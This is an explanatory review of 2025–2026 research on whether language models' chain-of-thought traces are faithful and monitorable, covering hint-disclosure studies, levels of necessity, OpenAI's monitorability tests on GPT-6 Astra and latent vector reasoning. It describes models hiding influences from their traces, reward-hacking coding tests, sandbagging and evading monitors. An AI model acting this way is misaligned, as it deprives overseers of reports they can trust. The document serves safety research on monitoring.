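Researchers shuffle a trace after the model has worked through the problem, when one of the sentences usually states the answer. The model then only has to find that answer, so the result doesn't show that it could write its steps in any order. He and colleagues also cut traces short, and accuracy then depended on how often the remaining part already gave the answer.

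Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, examined this last stage in three models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Liu took GSM8K problems that each model had solved with a trace, changed some of the numbers in the trace and had the model give its final answer. The table shows how often that answer was right. (The rows use slightly different sets of problems.)

| What the model reads before answering | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
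|---|---|---|---|
| Its original trace | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong intermediate numbers, right answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Right intermediate numbers, wrong answer | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| All numbers wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Right intermediate numbers, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No trace | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

These models mostly copied the last number in the trace. Errors in the working above it made almost no difference when that number was right, and correct working didn't help when it was wrong. Qwen and Llama copied the wrong final number more than 90% of the time. Gemma scored low even with its original trace because the test format suited it badly.

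When the models wrote traces and answers freely, the answer still matched the last number in the trace at least 96% of the time, so the editing didn't cause the copying. Copying also depended on the surrounding words. Qwen copied a wrong number 89% of the time when the text presented it as the answer, but 21% of the time when the text presented it as a note.

Copying the last number in a trace makes sense because that number is normally the result. How the right number got there matters more, but Liu makes no claim about that stage. The fifth row partly explains it. When the trace stopped before the result, the correct intermediate numbers raised Qwen's accuracy 29 points above its score with no trace. In about three quarters of the problems recovered by cutting the trace, the model had only one operation left.

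An experiment that corrupts the middle of a trace but leaves its last line intact can make the steps look useless when they weren't. Lanham and colleagues avoided this by having the model continue the trace after the mistake, so the final line could change too.

The shortcut may also occur mainly in small models doing arithmetic. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied an unfamiliar wrong number at most 30% of the time. Shuffling the steps did far more damage on tasks other than arithmetic than on GSM8K.

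### Training on traces from the wrong problem

A model might also learn to write traces that help it without being correct. Testing this requires checking every step, which is difficult with ordinary prose. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, an artificial version of grade-school maths. A program generates each problem, so researchers know exactly which quantities each step should use.

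They trained small models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters, on problems of up to 15 operations, varying only the traces. Some models were trained on correct traces, some on traces from unrelated problems, and some on traces with all the words in the first part scrambled and the remaining sentences unchanged. One more model was trained to give only the answer. The table shows how often each kind of model answered correctly.

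| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

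The model trained on other problems' traces never wrote a valid trace, but it still answered 82% of the familiar problems correctly. A model with no trace scored 88% (last row), so the irrelevant traces didn't help. The 82% is therefore not evidence that the content of a trace doesn't matter. The model trained on irrelevant traces got most of its correct answers on short problems that it could solve directly. On longer ones, it did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would score about 15%.

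Partly scrambled traces did help. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model scored 75% on problems with 15 operations, while the model with no trace scored 25%. Accuracy fell as the scrambled share grew, and with everything scrambled the model did worse than with no trace. None of the traces with 30% scrambled passed the checker, which rejects a whole trace if any part is unreadable. But most of their sentences were still in order, and the scrambled ones kept all their names and numbers. A trace can therefore fail a strict test and still be useful, but the useful part may well be the part a person could read.

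More worryingly, in the model that Puduppully and colleagues trained only on correct traces, the share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% on problems with 15 operations to 7.5% with 20 and 31.6% with 23. In about half of the invalid traces at 23 operations, a reader could find the error only by going back to the problem. The arithmetic was right and every symbol was defined, but usually a step used the wrong quantity.

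Luck probably explains some of the right answers that follow invalid traces. The researchers tested the model on 4,096 problems with 23 operations. It gave a right answer with a valid trace on 1,626 of them, and a right answer with an invalid trace on 750 (30%) of the other 2,470. Always answering zero would get about 15% right, so guesses of that kind might account for up to half of the 750. In the rest, the model may have reached the right answer by a route its trace didn't show, or its errors may have had no effect on the result.

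This model's traces became less reliable because the problems were longer than those it had trained on, not because anyone had given it a reason to hide anything. Puduppully and colleagues caution against extrapolating directly to frontier models, which are thousands of times larger and have learned from far more varied text. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that traces accurate on familiar problems will stay accurate on harder ones.

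### When the intermediate results appear

Another way to find out whether a model uses its steps is to look for the intermediate results inside the network. If they are there before the model starts writing, the trace may only restate what the model has already computed.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems with single-digit values, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The model writes out that B is 5 and then that A is 6. They trained a probe at every token and layer to read each variable's value from the model's internal activity.

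Before the trace began in Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe read the value of A correctly 18% of the time and the value of B 51% of the time. During the trace, probes read both values almost perfectly, typically a few tokens before the model wrote them. The other eight models showed the same pattern, although in Qwen2.5-32B the accuracy for B before the trace was 67%. When a problem included a third variable that didn't affect the answer, no probe read its value correctly more than 44% of the time, so the model apparently didn't compute it.

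Kudo and colleagues then replaced parts of the network's internal activity with those from a different problem. Replacing activity in the trace could change the final answer, but replacing it in the question could not once the model had written its trace. This is stronger evidence than the probes alone because it shows the model used what was in the trace.

They conclude that models compute their answers as they write. The result for B leaves some room for doubt, since a probe that is right half the time has detected some information about B. A simple probe can also miss a value that the network stores in a more complicated form. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a pre-registered study, repeated the two-step task with Qwen2.5-7B. It found no evidence that the model had B before it started writing, but its main test was inconclusive for the positions before the trace.

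In the same study, the model got 69% of the problems right without a trace and almost all of them right with one, a gain of about 30 points. So on most of these problems, the model apparently computed the answer through its written steps even though it could have answered correctly without them. An accuracy gain measures only whether a model needed its trace, so it doesn't count cases where the model used a trace it didn't need.

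### Right answers from wrong traces

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, report apparent evidence of content that readers can't see. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K with and without a trace. They then copied the internal activity at a single trace token into the end of the direct-answer prompt and let the model continue.

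| Model | Direct | With a trace | Right after at least one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8% | 89.2% | 99.7% |

Even among the roughly 200 problems that Llama got wrong with a trace, at least one copy produced the right answer for all but six.

The last column is much less impressive than it looks, because Mehrafarin and colleagues count a problem as recovered if any copy works. They copied from every token and about half of the layers, so a 100-token trace allows roughly 1,600 copies in Llama. If each copy had an independent 1-in-400 chance of succeeding by luck, about 98% of such problems would still count as recovered. When the researchers replaced the activity they had copied in the successful cases with random values, 20.7% of those copies still led to the right answer, so most of the successes, though not all, depended on what the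 researchers copied.

A simpler explanation for many of the successes is that the copied activity may have switched the model from answering directly to reasoning, and the model then solved the problem afresh. The model could write any text after the copy, and sometimes it wrote out a full set of steps. Two other results fit this explanation. Copies worked best when they came from the first quarter of a trace, before the model had done most of the calculation. In Llama, copies from verbs succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 19% for copies from the results of calculations. If the copied activity held a finished solution, copies from later in the trace and from results should have worked better.

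These results are therefore weak evidence that a wrong trace hides a right answer. A better test would allow only one copy per problem, chosen in advance, and make the model answer immediately afterwards.

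## Does a monitor see more when the trace is necessary?

Monitorability is how accurately a monitor, whether a person or a program, can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. It tends to be higher when the model can't do the task without its trace. But a large accuracy gain from reasoning doesn't guarantee that a monitor will find what it is looking for, because a trace can be necessary for reaching an answer and still omit something that influenced the answer.

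### Why hard reasoning might be readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why a trace might reveal what a model is doing. Models can't do some tasks without writing out their reasoning (necessity), and they often write out reasoning they could have done internally (propensity). Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, but it is unclear how many such cases came from necessity and how many from propensity.

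Long state-tracking tasks are hard to answer directly because a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The argument from necessity starts with this limit, which shows only that the text contains information the model uses. To argue that people can also read the text, Korbak and colleagues add that models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their ordinary sense, even though nothing in the architecture forces them to.

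If the most dangerous actions need long planning, a monitor should be able to read some of the plan. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for actions such as a model secretly copying itself to another server, but they leave open whether all the worst harms need difficult reasoning. They also warn that the readable part of a model's reasoning could be harmless while the incriminating part stays inside the network. They say a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when the model doesn't need the trace.

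### Hints on multiple-choice questions

The best-known monitoring failures come from tasks where the trace was optional. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early example. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. One cue was an answer attributed to an expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their traces.

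Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not in itself evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

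Young then tested 12 open models with the same six kinds of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. In a keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their traces but in only 28.6% of their answers to the user.

These percentages are imprecise, since Young got rates up to 12.9 points apart by classifying the same 10,276 cases in three ways. Young also counts a hint as influential if the answer changed when it was added, but Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that the answer can change by chance. Any small change to a prompt can alter one early token, which changes the rest of the trace. Young may therefore have counted some models as failing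 to disclose hints that didn't influence them.

Even so, the low rates are too low to be mostly noise. It's unclear how far they apply to harder tasks, because a model doesn't have to work anything out to follow a hint that the answer is C. It can settle on C at once and then write a rationalisation that never mentions the hint.

### When using the hint takes work

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued that this is why the earlier monitors failed. Their main result was that influences the model could use only by reasoning in writing became visible in its trace. Bürger and colleagues describe the measured monitorability as perfect or nearly perfect.

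Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, explains the result with Emmons and colleagues' distinction between traces that work as computation and traces that work as rationalisation. Models reported their steps accurately when the trace worked as computation, but couldn't be trusted to do so when it worked as rationalisation. Even when the trace worked as computation, enough training aimed at defeating the monitor eventually succeeded.

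A later paper by Emmons and others, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), argues more broadly that on sufficiently difficult tasks the trace becomes a necessary part of the computation, which forces models to reveal their reasoning. If models had to reveal everything that affects the answer, an overseer could use the accuracy gain as a guide to monitorability and trust a monitor on any task where the model fails when it answers directly.

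### Four levels of necessity

Bürger and colleagues tested that idea directly and found that it does not hold. They first split "necessary" into four levels, which depend on the task and the property the monitor checks for. For example, a model might diagnose patients while a monitor checks whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

| Level | What requires the trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
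| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could have made the diagnosis at once. |
| 1 | The answer | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but it can then take age into account in a single forward pass. |
| 2 | The influence | Age subtly shifts the written reasoning as it develops, and the model couldn't add its effect at the end. |
| 3.m | The influence, for at least m forward passes in a row | The model has to spend m consecutive passes mainly on the patient's age. |

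Anything that meets one level's requirements also meets those of the levels above it in the table. The hint experiments were mostly at level 0. Bürger and colleagues think that Emmons and colleagues very probably tested level 3.m, which leaves levels 1 and 2 unexplored.

To test for level 1, they started the model's response with "The final answer is:" and measured the probability it gave the target answer, which on the hard tasks is the correct one. They counted the trace as necessary if that probability was below 0.01. A model that gives the right diagnosis less than a 1% chance before it reasons can't be rationalising a diagnosis it has already reached.

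The cut-off is strict. Random guessing among ten possible diagnoses would give each one a 10% probability, so a probability below 1% means the model strongly favoured other diagnoses. However, forced openings like this can make a model look worse at answering directly than it is, so a few of the traces that passed the test may not have been necessary.

The test also rules out most ordinary benchmarks, since a four-option question is too easy to guess. Bürger and colleagues needed tasks with many possible answers on which a trace greatly improved accuracy, and they chose three:

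- diagnosing one of 10 thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient
- diagnosing one of 48 illnesses from a patient's age, sex and answers in an interview
- working out which of 14 sports an Olympic athlete competed in from 8 facts, such as height, weight and host city

### Working out the score

To find out how much one fact influences a model, the researchers ran the same case with and without it. Let p₁ be the model's accuracy with a trace when the fact is in the prompt, and p₀ its accuracy with a trace when they have deleted it. The smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced is

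$$R = \frac{\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}.$$

A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the traces that led to correct answers and judged whether each one used the fact in its reasoning. Call the share that did the articulation rate, a. The score at level 1 is

$$M_1 = \min\left(1,\ \frac{a}{R}\right).$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 reasoning traces for a hypothetical thyroid patient with the patient's sex in the prompt and gets 500 diagnoses right, then writes another 1,000 without it and gets 400 right. Then R = (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2, so the patient's sex must have influenced at least 100 of the 500 correct diagnoses. If the written reasoning uses the patient's sex in only 5 of those 500 traces, the articulation rate is 1% and the score is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. If it used the patient's sex in 150 of them, the ratio would be 1.5, which is capped at 1.

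This calculation favours the model. The other 400 correct diagnoses might also have depended on the patient's sex, even though the model could have reached that many without it. If so, the true rate of disclosure would be 5 in 500, or 1%, instead of 5%. A score near zero is therefore strong evidence of failure, but a score of 1 is weak evidence of success. A model could get a perfect score by claiming that every fact influenced it, because the method can't reliably identify facts that didn't.

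Bürger and colleagues calculated the score only if the fact raised accuracy by more than 8 points. With 1,000 traces in each condition, a fact with no effect would appear to pass that threshold at most about 0.02% of the time, compared with 14% for 100 traces. They then calculated the score from a fresh batch of traces. Reusing the first batch would have favored facts whose effects looked large partly by luck, which would have inflated R and made the models look less open than they were.

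### Patient sex and a query about thyroxine

The main results are for Qwen3-8B. On the thyroid task, two facts influenced the model's answers, but it almost never mentioned them. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and an entry in the patient's record called "query on thyroxine" (thyroxine is a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. Both scores were close to zero, although the model needed its trace to get these answers right.

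The two percentages are averages over cases the researchers selected because the fact made a substantial difference and the direct answer failed, so they don't apply to thyroid patients in general. But the failure is hard to dispute within those cases. The researchers checked 498 of the judge's labels by hand and agreed with 93% to 95% of them. They also read ten traces for each failure they found and agreed with the judge every time.

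On the 48-illness task, the model also left out the influence of age and sex much more often than a monitorable model would. Scores were below 1 for a question about family history of anaemia and the host city of the Olympics, but neither result was statistically significant.

The rationalisation theory doesn't fully explain why models leave hints out of their traces. For Qwen3-8B, the level 1 score was undefined on hinted MMLU questions, as expected, because the model didn't need a trace to choose the hinted option. But on some questions, two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, chose the hinted option with a trace and almost never without one. Their traces on those questions still often didn't mention the hint, even though the models can't have been defending an answer they already had.

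A model might use its trace to interpret the laboratory values and then take the patient's sex into account in one pass just before it answers. That would be a failure at level 1 only. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took traces that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the point where its preferred diagnosis stopped changing. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt, kept the trace and the network's stored activity for it unchanged, and made the model answer immediately. The patient's sex then had only about 7% of its usual effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine query.

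So most of the influence had to act while the model was writing its trace, which puts these failures at level 2 or higher. One weakness of the test is that the model had already settled on a diagnosis by the point chosen for the test. A fact introduced that late may fail to overturn the diagnosis, even if a single pass could have used it slightly earlier. Choosing an earlier point wouldn't solve the problem, because the model might not have finished the reasoning it needed.

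Nobody knows why the model leaves these facts out. It may compare a laboratory value with the normal range for women without mentioning that it chose that range, much as a doctor might. The patient's sex may instead influence many small judgements without becoming a topic of the reasoning. Or the model may reason about it explicitly inside the network and not write it down, which is the only one of these explanations that looks much like concealment.

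The experiments have other limits. They covered four models with at most 31 billion parameters, because even that took about 5,000 hours of computation on specialised chips. All of the tasks were harmless, so the results don't show that a model planning something dangerous would leave the plan out of its trace. The method also assumes that a fact with a sizeable effect was one of the main factors in the answer, though it may only have changed the answer in close cases.

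### What the influence itself requires

These results are compatible with those of Emmons and colleagues. In both studies, the model needed its trace to reach the answer. In Emmons and colleagues' study, the model probably also had to work through the influence step by step, and those steps appeared in the text. A patient's sex needs no steps of its own, so it can affect a diagnosis throughout a long trace without the model ever writing a sentence about it.

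Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become readable if it needs enough consecutive passes, but they haven't tested this or estimated how many it would take. Even then, the model could in principle carry out those passes while writing words unrelated to the influence. Some models get small gains from filler tokens, which suggests that this isn't impossible.

Their example of a coding model shows why the distinction matters for oversight. The model may need a long trace to understand a difficult assignment and realise that it can't complete the work honestly. But it can plan a simple cheat, such as hard-coding the expected test results, in a single pass. The trace would then greatly improve the model's accuracy on the assignment, yet it might contain no reasoning about cheating. If the cheat also needed careful planning, a monitor would have a much better chance of finding the plan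 in the trace.

An accuracy gain therefore establishes level 1 at most. To judge whether a monitor would catch a particular kind of misbehaviour, an overseer needs to know how much written reasoning that misbehaviour requires. Researchers have hardly begun to measure this.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., ICML 2026) measures what monitors can predict, but does not first check whether the trace was necessary. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), Guan et al. use three kinds of test. In the first, researchers change the prompt or environment, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the model. In the second, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took to a correct answer. In the third, the monitor has to predict behaviour that the researchers can check separately, such as whether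 the model cheated on an impossible coding task.

They compare monitors that are given only the trace, only the model's actions and final answers, or everything. Their score for the first kind of test uses a ratio that Bürger and colleagues later adapted and that *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also uses. Their overall score also penalises false alarms, because it multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero, while one that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

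OpenAI reports that monitors that read the trace do substantially better than monitors that see only actions, and that monitorability generally rises as traces get longer. The second finding fits the idea that necessary traces reveal more, since harder problems need longer traces. But it isn't direct evidence, because a model might also write a long trace it doesn't need.

### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

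In September 2026, OpenAI used these tests on GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". Monitors that read only the trace did worse with Astra at most trace lengths, although the difference narrowed as traces got longer.

According to OpenAI, the fall is mostly because Astra writes shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, that leave out the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI attributes this to "reduced propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". Astra's high scores for direct answers support the claim that Astra has less need to verbalize its reasoning.

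Two of the tests don't fit this explanation as well. On one about destructive actions and on Patient Opinion, which uses health questions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when OpenAI compared traces of similar length. The change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces appeared unrelated to the change. This resembles the hidden influence of a patient's sex, although OpenAI didn't test whether Astra needed its trace for these questions.

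Monitors that saw only actions and final answers, however, did better with Astra than with Sol. On Patient Opinion, this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often. On some other tests, the difference came from mistakes by the monitor or the grader.

OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, but it saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. If a task requires reasoning, Astra doesn't seem able to hide that reasoning. This is more reassuring about plans that take many steps than about influences that take few, and Astra can do more in a few steps than earlier models could.

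### Failure without a trace as evidence of safety

In a safety case, a developer presents its evidence and reasons for believing that a model probably won't cause a catastrophe. Until now, developers have mostly argued that their models aren't capable of causing one. Schulz proposes an alternative for models that are too capable for that argument. The developer first shows that the model can't do the dangerous task without its trace, and then that a monitor would catch the reasoning that makes the task possible.

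For the first part, developers would run their existing evaluations of dangerous abilities while preventing the model from writing any intermediate reasoning. A poor score would count in favour of safety. For the second part, the trace can be an incomplete account of the model's thinking. The model can do harmless work internally or write irrelevant things, provided that it can't do the dangerous reasoning unseen.

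In the first part, unlike in an ordinary study of accuracy, underestimating what the model can do without a trace is worse than overestimating it. If the model manages to reason in its visible reply, it will look more capable without a trace than it is, and the developer may reject a sound safety case. But the model may instead do badly because the test format is unfamiliar, because it lacks filler tokens that would have helped, or because it is underperforming on purpose. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the model needs its trace. A cautious tester should therefore rely on the set-up that produces the highest direct score.

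The results from Bürger and colleagues show a gap between the two parts. Suppose a model needs a trace to write a complicated program, but could decide in a single pass to leave out a security check. It can't write the program without the trace, so it passes the first part. But a monitor reading the trace might find pages of ordinary programming and nothing about the decision. The argument is more convincing for tasks where the harmful plan itself takes many steps, such as escaping from a secure server. Schulz accepts that any route to catastrophe without readable reasoning needs a separate safety case.

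The first part also goes out of date. Time horizons for direct answers have been growing, so if one model can't do a task without a trace, a developer can't assume that the next model won't be able to either. Korbak and colleagues had warned that fewer tasks would need written reasoning as models did more of it internally.

### When the steps are vectors instead of words

Some experimental models reason without writing words. After each step, the model feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers called a vector, back in as its next input. A monitor can read the question and the answer but not the reasoning between them. The argument from necessity also fails for these models. Each vector step adds to their opaque serial depth, so long reasoning no longer has to pass through words.

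Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, measured what a monitor loses. They trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B to answer directly, to write out steps, or to use vectors with either of two methods, CODI and SIM-CoT. These are their accuracies on GSM8K and on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions:

| Steps before the answer | GSM8K | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
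| None | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Written | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Vectors (CODI) | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Vectors (SIM-CoT) | 56.1% | 64.4% |

On maths, vectors kept most of the accuracy gain from written steps. On the commonsense questions there was no gain to keep.

Ferreira and colleagues then added the correct answer to each question as a suggestion from the user and trained the models further to use it. They tested whether monitors could tell when the suggestion had changed the model's answer. On maths, monitors that could read the written steps did better than those that saw only the answer. When the model relied on the suggestion, its answer contradicted its last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise, so monitors could detect the influence even though the model didn't mention the suggestion. On the commonsense questions, reading the steps gave no advantage, because the model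 could write a plausible case for whichever option it had chosen.

Monitors could still detect the influence in models that used vectors, but only by examining the models' internals. A probe that read the network's activity at the answer was the best monitor for most tasks and models. Translating the vectors back into words worked fairly well for maths, where the translations often contained numbers from the calculation. On the commonsense questions, one translator produced almost only phrases beginning with "People".

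The probes were less dependable on questions from a different source. Their accuracy here is the chance that they rank a case of reliance above a case without it, so guessing would score 50%. On a new set of maths questions, they scored 91% for the model with written steps and 85% to 87% for the models with vectors. On a new set of social questions, they scored 76% with written steps, 74% with CODI and 53% with SIM-CoT.

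Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a model which reasons in vectors isn't necessarily harder to monitor. That may be right for this one behaviour, in a 1-billion-parameter model they had trained to show it. But a probe needs access to the network and labelled examples of what it should find. It is much harder to replace someone reading words, who can notice a problem nobody had thought to look for.

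Reports that Astra is a looped transformer raised a similar worry, although Astra still writes its trace in words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would take the technique further, until none of a model's reasoning steps are readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.
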